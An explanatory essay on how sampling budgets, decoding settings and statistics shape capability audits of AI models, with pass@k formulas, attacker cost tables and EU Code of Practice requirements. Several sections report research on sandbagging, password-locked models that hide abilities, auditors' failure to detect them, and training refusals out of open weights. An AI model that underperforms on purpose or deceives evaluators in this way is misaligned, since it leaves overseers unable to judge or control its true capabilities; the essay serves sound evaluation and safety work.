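# How the number of attempts in an audit changes what it concludes about suppressed AI capabilities

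## What an audit of suppressed capabilities claims

An audit for suppressed capabilities tests whether an AI model can do something under some conditions that it does not do in ordinary use. Developers and government institutes run such audits mainly to look for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks, before they decide how widely to release a model and with what safeguards. A capability counts as suppressed whatever the cause. The developer may have trained the model to decline certain requests or tried to erase a body of knowledge from it, and a model may also score lower on tests than its ability would allow. Elicitation is any effort to bring out a model's best performance, whether by asking many times, rewording the request, adding tools or training the model further.

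Suppose an auditor runs a model on one task 100 times with the same prompt, sees 100 failures and reports that the capability is absent. A model that succeeded one time in ten under these conditions would fail all 100 attempts in only about one in 38,000 audits, so the auditor can reasonably dismiss that possibility. But a model that succeeded one time in a hundred would fail all 100 attempts in 37% of audits. The word "absent" also covers what the model would do with different wording, a longer length limit or a little extra training. The failures are weak evidence about those cases because they all come from one prompt, one group of settings and one length limit.

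### How a model draws its answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Software then picks a token using a decoding rule and adds it to the text. Depending on the rule, the same prompt can lead to different answers on different tries.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Other rules draw a token at random, and temperature and top-p control the draw. Temperature is a number T that divides every token's score before the scores are converted to probabilities, so a token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T). The lower T is, the more the probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens. Top-p limits the draw to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a chosen threshold.

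Suppose that at one step, the right token has a probability of 0.1 at temperature 1 and a single wrong token has 0.9. The right token's probability falls to about 1.2% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 25% at temperature 2. Greedy decoding never picks it, and repeating the attempt doesn't help because the same input gives the same output. Sampling with a top-p of 0.8 never picks it either, because the wrong token alone passes that threshold. Under either rule the model would fail every attempt, however many it made, even though it has a 10% chance of picking the right token with ordinary sampling at temperature 1.

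Evaluations of unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, have run into this problem. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leak@k* that the usual benchmarks judge almost entirely by greedy answers. They asked one unlearned model for the name of an invented author. None of 128 answers contained the right name with top-p at 0.2, but the name appeared when they raised top-p to 1.0 and left the temperature unchanged. A model that had never seen the author's details got the name wrong at both settings, so a lucky guess is unlikely here. On that benchmark, top-p mattered more than temperature. With top-p at 0.2, drawing more answers barely increased the leakage, even at temperature 1.

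The best temperature also depends on how many answers the auditor will draw. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best for one small code-writing model when it had a single attempt, and 0.8 when it had a hundred, since extra attempts add little if the answers are nearly identical.

Outside auditors often cannot choose the temperature or top-p. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* (2026), Anthropic tells users to omit both settings. For the preceding model, AWS's page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists 1.0 as the only accepted temperature and 0.99 as the only accepted top-p. The Chinese developer Moonshot fixes top-p at 0.95 for one of its Kimi models, so tokens in the improbable tail can never appear, however many times the auditor samples the model.

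### From one attempt to many

An attempt is one complete try at a task: a single answer, or a whole run by an agent, meaning a model that works through many steps with tools. Write p for the chance that one attempt succeeds at a given task with a given prompt and settings (this p has nothing to do with the one in top-p). One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

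pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% in one attempt, 10% in ten and 63% in a hundred. The 37% in the auditor's case is the chance that all hundred attempts fail.

| p | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
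| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 on three programming problems with Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. A single attempt at the hardest problem has a 199 in 200 chance of failing.

Papers usually report pass@k as an average over many tasks, and the formula does not apply to averages. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. If p had been 0.288 for every problem, a hundred samples would have solved almost all of them. But p varied widely and was close to zero for many problems.

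Long agent runs are expensive, so auditors make few of them and can miss a capability even at much higher values of p. In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If the true rate is 0.3, a single run would fail 70% of the time, and three runs would all fail about a third of the time.

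### Why an attempt fails

A model can fail several attempts in a row because it lacks the capability. It can also fail because unlearning weakened the capability without removing it, because it refuses, or because it is sandbagging, which means performing below its true ability on an evaluation.

Refusals are the easiest of these to spot, provided the auditor keeps the records. Some come from the model and others from separate classifiers that screen requests. Anthropic marks the classifiers' refusals with a distinct code and lets users automatically re-run a declined request on an older model. An auditor who turned that option on without logging it would be grading the older model's answers to those requests. Mundane faults can also look like inability. A tight token limit can cut off a reply while the model is still reasoning, before it has written an answer. *Open-World Evaluations for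 Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) also lists CAPTCHAs and broken infrastructure.

Sandbagging is harder to detect. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies an old test from clinical psychology to language models answering multiple-choice questions. With four options, a person who knows nothing scores about 25%, so a person who scores far below that must know the answers in order to avoid them. But when the small models in that study were told to underperform, they mostly favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers.

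Researchers create known cases of hidden ability by training models to hide what they can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The password lets the experimenter confirm that the ability is still there. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors five models, two locked in this way and three that were harmless but behaved oddly. After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the auditors classified one of the five correctly. They missed one locked model and judged all three harmless models to be sandbagging.

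The cause matters to an auditor because it affects what to expect after release. If the capability is absent, further attempts will produce only lucky guesses. If unlearning has left p at 0.001, a million ordinary requests will produce about a thousand successes without anyone trying to bypass the unlearning. A model that refuses still has its full ability, so the protection lasts only as long as the refusals do. With sandbagging, p is different in the test from p elsewhere, and more samples from the test will not reveal the gap. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) distinguishes misuse by people, where only the abilities that people can bring out count, from a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator managed to find.

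### What the budget consists of

The sampling budget is the number of attempts allowed per task and the prompts and tokens those attempts may use. Hours of human work, access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and feedback on whether an attempt succeeded also affect what an auditor can find. The right amount of each resource depends on whose attempts the audit is meant to represent.

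More attempts do not always make up for too few tokens per attempt. In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on six long hacking tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It solved five of them every time, and it solved the sixth every time as well once the institute lifted the cap. If a task needs more tokens than the cap allows, the chance of success per attempt (p) is zero under the cap, so even a thousand capped attempts would all fail.

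The prompt and the software around the model can matter just as much. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in programs. Another team gave the same model a better scaffold, the program that feeds it information and runs its commands, and it exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when allowed several. An auditor who had only repeated the original set-up would have had little reason to expect such an improvement.

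Access to weights made the largest difference in the sandbagging game. When Taylor and colleagues allowed training, a single correct worked example restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so it was poor evidence that a model had been hiding an ability. After another 80 person-hours, the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. The researchers also caution that training may restore hidden abilities more easily in password-locked models than in a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

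The need for feedback is easy to overlook because pass@k assumes it. The measure counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts is right, but this helps users only if they can tell which one. Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem from an improved version of Codex. The model solved 77.5% of the problems when tests picked out a working program, but 44.5% when the researchers chose one program by the model's average confidence. That was not far above the 37.7% it solved with a single sample.

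### Three claims of different strength

An auditor who has seen only failures can claim that the model does not do the task by default, that it does not do it within a stated budget, or that it cannot do it.

The claim that a model "does not by default" show a capability describes ordinary use: a plain prompt, the standard settings, and one or a few attempts. A modest test can support this claim, and it is often worth knowing. Problems arise when readers or the researchers themselves treat it as a stronger claim. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) screened 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% state whether the reasoning mode was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that when a paper omits such settings, its claim about a model's capability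 is really about one test configuration.

Saying that a model "does not within this budget" complete a task includes the test conditions in the claim. The AI Security Institute words its positive results this way. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would complete 80% of hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, as long as they resemble the tasks in its own collection. A negative result can take the same form, with an upper limit on p, the chance of success per attempt, which statisticians can compute even when there are no successes. In April the institute also reported that Mythos Preview had failed a second simulated attack, on industrial control equipment, with 100 million tokens per attempt. It added that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking such equipment, since the model had got stuck in the office-network part of the exercise.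 In May a newer version of the model completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts. That does not prove the April version could have done it, but concluding in April that the model "cannot" would have been a poor guide to what the newer version did a month later.

To say that a model cannot do something is to make a claim about every prompt, setting and budget. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has a capability if it shows it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. For translation, such a prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. To conclude that a model lacks a capability in this sense, an auditor must rule out prompts that nobody has thought of. Even then, the conclusion applies only to people who can do no more than prompt the model, because someone with the weights could still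 bring out the capability through training.

Mahran (2026) states the objection mathematically in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. If a model can tell apart everything its evaluator can, there is a way for it to answer exactly as a weaker model would, and no behavioural test can then distinguish the two. The proof does not show whether any actual model could find and sustain such answers, so it gives no estimate of how often audits go wrong in practice. It does show that an auditor who concludes from failed attempts alone that a model "cannot" do something is assuming that the model cooperated. The auditor should state that assumption and give grounds for it.

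## Deciding whose attempts the audit stands for

An auditor who reports that a model does not show a capability "within this budget" has to choose the budget, and the choice depends on whose attempts the audit should represent. A hundred failures are much more reassuring about someone who will try five times than about someone who will try ten thousand times. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that many describe attackers too vaguely to guide this choice. One of the most specific policies, from the AI company Magic, describes a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and some name no actor at all. Zhang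 asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects an attacker's time and money, but most of these policies don't give enough detail to answer.

### Human adversaries and deployment inputs

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting it, building software around it or training it further. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do if its deployment inputs unlock dangerous behaviour, even if nobody is trying to cause it. Both use a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous as whatever it replaces. The stand-in for human adversaries is a red team, which attacks the model on the developer's behalf. For deployment inputs, the developer builds a version of the model that behaves as badly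 as an untrusted model plausibly might.

Budgets of attempts, prompts and hours suit human adversaries, who run out of money and patience. Redwood Research considers a red team good enough if its labour and skill make it at least as capable as the people it stands in for. Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is larger than the likely combined pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably more skilled person for person. If outside researchers publish better methods, the contractors can use them too. At 40 hours a week each, they would work 4,000 hours a week. The sandbagging audit by Taylor and colleagues took 240 person-hours in total, which one determined person could work in six weeks.

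The comparison holds only while the model and its surroundings stay the same. No red team can match the whole machine-learning research community, so Redwood Research recommends repeating the evaluation as methods improve. Repeating it helps only if the model has stayed on secure servers, so that the developer can still act on the result.

An audit that stands for deployment inputs needs different evidence. The relevant number is how many inputs the model will receive, most of them from people with no interest in the capability. More samples will not expose sandbagging, so Redwood Research relies on arguments about training, for example that training the model on the dangerous task would have removed the sandbagging. An auditor who has carefully imitated a human attacker may still have learned little about what the model would do of its own accord.

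### From a threat to a number of attempts

The number of attempts does not fully describe an attacker. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) studies attackers who copy a model by training another one on its answers. It defines them by their total number of queries, the number of distinct prompts and their kind of access to the model. A hundred queries, for example, could be one prompt sent a hundred times or a hundred different prompts. It does not count computation on the attacker's own machine. An auditor of suppressed capabilities must count it when the model's weights are open, because the attacker's own machine then produces the attempts.

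The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has published tiers of money, time and headcount to describe who might steal a model's weights. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies them to criminals who use AI. Its lowest tier is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. The next is one to three people with about $10,000, and the one after that is a syndicate comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. RAND's own definition of the $10,000 tier, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is one person working for several weeks. These amounts cover a whole operation, so only part of the money would go on using a model.

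An auditor needs a price per attempt to convert a budget into a number of attempts. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular measured this price for hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, $1,000 buys 100 runs, which give a person an even chance of at least one success if the chance of success per attempt is about 1 in 145. A budget of $100,000 buys 10,000 runs, which give an even chance if the chance per attempt is about 1 in 14,400. If every run cost $60, the same budgets would buy only 16 and 1,666 runs.

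Short answers are far cheaper. Zhang gives a price of $3 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, in April 2026. At that price, a 1,000-token answer costs 0.3 cents, so $1,000 buys about 330,000 answers, ignoring the charge for reading the prompt. An attacker with $1,000 could therefore make 100 attempts at the more expensive kind of task, but hundreds of thousands at a task that needs only a short answer.

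The table combines these figures for four actors. The numbers in the third column are assumptions, and an auditor with better information should replace them.

| Actor | Sourced | Assumed | Attempts at one long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Subscription at $20 a month | 2 hours, 3 wordings, no training access, little patience | 5 |
| Patient individual | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 in total | $1,000 for the model, 80 hours, 50 wordings, no training access | 100 |
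| Funded group | About ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million in total | $100,000 for the model, 5,000 hours, 1,000 wordings, some training through the provider | 10,000 |
| Holder of open weights | Full training access, no controls by a provider | Money, hours and wordings like those of any actor above | No fixed number |

Zhang reports that $20 is the price of Anthropic's Claude Pro subscription in April 2026. The casual user's five attempts are a guess about patience and have little to do with money. For the individual and the group, the number of attempts depends mostly on the assumption that they spend a tenth of their money on the model. If they spent all of it, they could afford 1,000 and 100,000 runs respectively. The table also assumes that they use all their attempts on one task. If an operation had ten difficult steps, they would have a tenth as many attempts for each.

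Records of past attacks give some idea of which row matters. Zhang draws on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. Elsewhere, the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost $69 million. Among 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, one in five took no more than ten days to plan, while some took years. An audit that imitates the patient individual would cover a typical plot but not rare, expensive ones like September 11.

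### The attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study

Open-weight models are hard to fit into such a table because people who have the weights can share their work. One group can pay to train the refusals out of a model and publish the result, which a casual user can then download without special skill. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

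Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI ran the study to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. The researchers assumed an adversary with technical expertise, a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars and the ability to collect specialised data. This adversary also had good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers then acted as the adversary, using OpenAI's own training software on the larger of the two models.

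One round of training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while keeping the model's scores on general tests. Training on biology with a web browser raised many biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. Training on hacking tasks made little difference. The original model had never refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. The trained versions scored below OpenAI's o3 on almost every test, which contributed to the decision to release the weights.

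The researchers also fitted a curve to their results and estimated that repetition alone would solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles at 367 attempts per task. That many attempts would cost about $3,700 at AISI's average price, which comes from other models and tasks, so the patient individual could pay for them out of the full $10,000. Wallace and colleagues think that so many attempts may be feasible for well-resourced actors who work in private, for instance by searching open-source code for flaws. They expect the number to deter an intruder on a live system, who wants to stay unnoticed. The same person may therefore be able to make hundreds of attempts to find a flaw but only a handful to use it.

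"Worst case" overstates what the study tested. Its training dataset was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The software around the model was simple, and the researchers did not try to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. A real attacker could go further on each of these points, although few attackers would have OpenAI's training methods.

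### What lowers and raises the effective budget

Most attackers cannot use all the attempts they can afford. A provider can cap each account's requests. If the cap allows ten long runs a day, a single account would need almost three years to complete the funded group's 10,000 runs.

With account bans, any failed attempt may be the last. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability p and that, after a failure, the provider closes the account with probability b. The chance of succeeding before the account closes is

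p / (p + (1 − p)b).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (p = 0.01) and a 5% chance of getting the account banned (b = 0.05), a user has a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned, however much money they have left. With five accounts the chance rises to 60%, so the protection bans give depends on how hard it is to open another account. People who have a model's open weights face no caps or bans.

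An attacker also has to recognise a correct answer. They can tell at once whether a program that breaks into a computer works, but checking a laboratory procedure might take a week. At that rate, one person could check about 13 answers in three months. If p is 0.01 and all the answers look equally convincing, the chance that at least one of those 13 is correct is 12%, even if the model has produced 10,000. Choosing the most common answer may not help. Wallace and colleagues found that it did not improve results on a multiple-choice biology test.

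Attempts by different people add up, however. Suppose 1,000 people each make five attempts at a task with p = 0.0001. Each person has a 0.05% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 39% if the attempts are independent. Five attempts would be the right number for testing what one of these people can do, and 5,000 for testing whether any of them will succeed. If the person who succeeds then publishes the prompt, the next person may start with a much higher p. Redwood Research's example also accounts for the number of people, since it compares the contractors with all the likely terrorists together.

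### How a budget goes out of date

A fixed dollar budget can buy more each year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with a newer model. A $1,000 budget would have bought about 3,300 answers of that quality at the earlier date and 2.5 million at the later one.

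The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level first appears. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 75-fold a year at that point and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If dangerous skills follow the same pattern, their price falls fastest in the months after an audit first finds them. Roodman and Bye base their estimate on benchmarks, though, and warn against reading it as exact.

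The 13-fold fall is in the price of the cheapest model at a given level of ability, which may be a different model each year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) followed the list prices of individual models from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that the price per token of the same model fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more ability for similar money. At Zhu's rate, $1,000 that buys 100 runs of an audited model today would buy about 107 runs of it a year later. At Epoch AI's rate, it would buy about 1,300 runs, but of whichever model was then the cheapest at the same level. Zhu could not observe private discounts, so large customers may have seen bigger price cuts.

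Falling prices matter little for a claim about one particular model, which better prompts and software are more likely to overturn. A claim about what anyone can do with $1,000 goes out of date much faster. Repeating the audit on the same model would not update that claim, because an attacker would by then use a newer model, which might suppress the capability less well or not at all. Reporting both the number of attempts and their cost lets later readers convert between the two at current prices.

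### Realistic budgets and worst cases

Zhang wants evaluators to describe the attacker before they begin testing. Otherwise, two laboratories may seem to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers, which makes their results impossible to compare. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* similarly argues that a defence against copying is meaningful only relative to a concrete attacker. An auditor with an unlimited budget could also train a model until it learned a skill it never had, and the result would not show whether the model's safeguards stop ordinary criminals.

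AISI argues that a fixed budget can mislead decision-makers. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could take it past a threshold for extra safeguards. AISI therefore wants policymakers and developers to have estimates of a model's maximum ability. Evaluators who try to be realistic may also tend to set budgets too low. Zhang, who favours realistic profiles, warns that evaluations with trivial spending may systematically underestimate well-funded attackers.

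A defender of realistic budgets can answer that nobody tests the true worst case. Even OpenAI's study assumed an attacker who had seven figures to spend but could not train a model from scratch. That limit is sensible, because someone who could build an equivalent model would gain little from the released one. But it is still an assumption about the attacker, and it needs justifying as much as a limit of $1,000 and 100 runs does.

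The best argument for testing beyond the realistic budget is that some mistakes are irreversible. If a developer underestimates the users of a hosted model, it can add safeguards or withdraw access once it notices misuse, but it cannot recall published weights. Overestimating attackers, though, can keep a useful model from people who would do no harm with it. A realistic budget with a margin and regular re-testing therefore seems reasonable for a hosted model. Before releasing weights, a developer has good reason to mount the strongest attack it can, including training.

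If only the number of attempts is in dispute, the auditor often does not have to choose one. A record of 10,000 separate attempts shows what people who make 5, 100 or 10,000 attempts could expect, as long as they use the same prompts and settings. The auditor has to test separately for people who can retrain the model, because a retrained model's success rate does not show how the original would respond to someone who can only prompt it.

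### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's guidance combines a realistic minimum with a margin. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. According to Georgetown University's research centre CSET (2025), regulators presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act.

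Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatory companies to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also match the software and tools with which they expect people to use the model. Their methods should minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives the evaluators, for example by sandbagging. Suggested methods include adjusting rate limits and the amount of computation per answer, changing the tools and surrounding software, prompt engineering and fine-tuning.

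The words "at least" make imitating a realistic attacker the minimum. Measure 4.1 adds a safety margin, which must allow for under-elicitation and for improvements in capability after the assessment. Appendix 1 lists the number of users and the potential number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the possible sources of risk. A company that tested one attacker's budget but ignored how many such attackers there might be would omit something it must consider under the Code.

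The Code calls for enough computing to allow long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and it describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, but it does not set a number of attempts, prompts or tokens. Five evaluators working eight hours a day for 20 days would put in 800 hours. That is ten times the patient individual's assumed 80 hours but less than a sixth of the funded group's 5,000, so whether it is enough depends on the scenario.

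Companies write these scenarios themselves. Measure 6.1 requires them to specify which threat actors they are defending against when they protect weights from theft, but Appendix 3.2 does not similarly require them to state the budget of the attacker the evaluators imitated. Outsiders may also find it hard to check the choice, since CSET notes that companies only have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, and only under limited conditions.

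## Estimating success from the samples taken

An audit involves two numbers: k, the attempts available to the person it represents, and n, the samples the auditor draws to estimate how likely k attempts are to succeed. Drawing exactly k samples gives a poor estimate, because the result for a single task would be either "solved" or "not solved", and a repeat of the audit could easily reverse it. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples for each programming problem and reported pass@k only for k up to 100.

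### The standard estimator

If c of the n samples succeed, the standard estimate is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Imagine each result written on a card, and a random hand of k cards dealt from the n. C(n, k) counts all possible hands and C(n − c, k) counts the hands that contain only failures. The estimate is therefore the chance that a random subset of k samples contains at least one success.

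Suppose 2 of 200 samples succeed (n = 200, c = 2) and we want to estimate the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts (k = 50). The chance that 50 samples drawn at random without replacement include neither success is (150/200) × (149/199), or 56.2%, so the estimate is 43.8%. Using c/n = 0.01 as p in the simple formula gives only 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. As Chen and colleagues explain, this amounts to drawing with replacement. The same failure can then be drawn several times, and 50 draws cover only about 44 different samples on average.

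The simple formula is also biased: its average over many audits is too low. Pass@k climbs steeply while p is small and then flattens out, so overestimating p raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. Suppose p is 0.01, so the true pass@50 is 39.5%. If an audit of 200 samples happens to produce exactly two successes, the simple formula gives the right answer. But other audits will produce none, or one, or five, and over all of them the simple formula averages 35.9%, while the standard estimator averages 39.5%. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. With the simple formula, a model can therefore seem more capable just because the auditor drew more samples.

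An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. Two successes in 200 samples give a 95% confidence interval for p of about 0.12% to 3.6%, which corresponds to a pass@50 of 6% to 84%. If p is 1%, 13% of 200-sample audits will have no successes, and their estimate of pass@50 will be zero. *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the estimator also needs at least k samples per task. Estimating pass@k for a k larger than the number of samples therefore requires extrapolation.

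### What zero successes rule out

Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a small trial suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive an exact upper limit for this case. They look for the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen with a probability of only α:

(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n).

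At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), the upper limit on p after 0 successes in 100 attempts is 2.95%, close to the 3/n that doctors use as a rule of thumb. Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval instead, which puts the limit at 3.6%. Some common methods, such as the bootstrap, fail altogether. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, and if those are all failures, every resample will be too. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that the bootstrap interval then runs from zero to zero.

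Putting the limit on p into the formula for pass@k gives

upper limit on pass@k = 1 − 0.05^(k/n).

When n equals k, this is always 95%. A hundred failures are compatible with a pass@100 of 95%, as ten thousand are with a pass@10,000 of 95%. An auditor who makes exactly as many attempts as an attacker would, and sees no successes, has learned very little about that attacker's chances.

The limit is 5% or less when 0.05^(k/n) is at least 0.95. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n/k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4. The auditor therefore needs about 58 failed attempts, with no successes, for every attempt the attacker can make.

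| Attempts, all failures | Number when k = 100 | 95% upper limit on pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| k | 100 | 95% |
| 2 × k | 200 | 78% |
| 10 × k | 1,000 | 26% |
| 20 × k | 2,000 | 14% |
| 58.4 × k | 5,841 | 5% |
| 298 × k | 29,807 | 1% |

The rule is affordable for short questions but usually too expensive for long agent tasks. At AISI's average price of $10 per long hacking run, 5,841 attempts at one task cost about $58,000, and they only rule out success by someone who spends $1,000. The same number of 1,000-token answers, at 0.3 cents each, costs about $18.

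Even this number is often too small, because it works only if every attempt fails. Suppose p is 0.0002. Pass@100 is then 2%, below the 5% threshold, but 5,841 attempts would produce at least one success in 69% of audits. With one success, the auditor needs about 92 × k attempts to get the limit below 5%, and with two successes, about 123 × k.

The same formula does not apply if an auditor starts with 58 × k samples and extends the audit after a success. Suppose pass@100 is exactly 5%, so any claim that it is lower is false. An auditor who fixes n at 5,841 will make that false claim in 5% of audits, while one who allows two extensions, to 92 × k and then 123 × k, will make it in about 9%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same limit for false alarms by detectors of AI-written text, requires the tester to fix the size of the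 audit before seeing any results. It also warns against reading the limit as a probability that the true rate is low. The 95% describes how often the method gives a valid limit over many audits.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a method, based on an imaginary gambler, for testers who want to look at the results as they go. In a simple version for a single task with a constant p, the gambler tests whether p could be as high as some value u by starting with $1 and betting on failure at every attempt. Each attempt multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(u − x), where x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. If p is u or higher, the bets do not favour the gambler, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check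 after every attempt and rule out u once the money passes $20. If every attempt fails, spreading the initial dollar evenly over all bet sizes raises the number of attempts required from 58 × k to about 88 × k.

Li and colleagues need a more complex version because they instead estimate the probability that the next output will contain a kind of failure not yet seen. That probability falls as testing finds new kinds.

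### What pooling tasks can add

Most audits include many tasks, so the auditor may want to add up the failures. If a model fails all 100 attempts at each of 50 tasks, it has failed 5,000 times, and using 5,000 for n in the formula limits the average pass@100 over these tasks to 5.8%. This limit holds even if p varies between tasks. For a given average p, variation makes it less likely that every attempt fails and also lowers the average pass@100, so the limit is conservative.

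But the average can be below 5.8% even if the model cannot do 49 of the tasks and has a pass@100 of 95% on the other one. If that task is the dangerous one, the average offers little reassurance. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) study limits that hold for every category at once, such as every species that an ecologist has failed to find. In its simplest form, the limit on p for each of M tasks is ln(M/α)/n. With 50 tasks and 100 attempts each, that is 6.9%, which allows a pass@100 of over 99%. Keeping every task's pass@100 below 5% takes about 13,500 failures per task instead of 5,841. Colombi and colleagues warn that if an auditor counts only the tasks with no successes as M to save attempts, the limit fails more often than it should, because the results decided which tasks to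 count.

The auditor may also want to draw conclusions about tasks outside the test. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards institute, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. If the 50 tasks are a random sample from such a population, finding no successes is consistent with an average pass@100 of up to 5.8% across the population. Raising the number of attempts per task to 10,000 would not lower this limit, because 5.8% of the population could be easy tasks that the sample missed. To lower it, the auditor would need to test more tasks. Choosing tasks by hand for their relevance to a threat is often sensible, but the calculation then no longer applies because the sample isn't random.

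Statistical models can extract more information from a small number of samples by making assumptions about how p varies. Kazdan and colleagues assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the successes and failures on all tasks together. They also direct new attempts to the tasks with the fewest successes, since at large k the result depends almost entirely on the tasks where p is close to zero. Tasks then receive unequal numbers of attempts, which the fitted model can handle. The standard estimator is biased in that case, because it assumes that n did not depend on the results.

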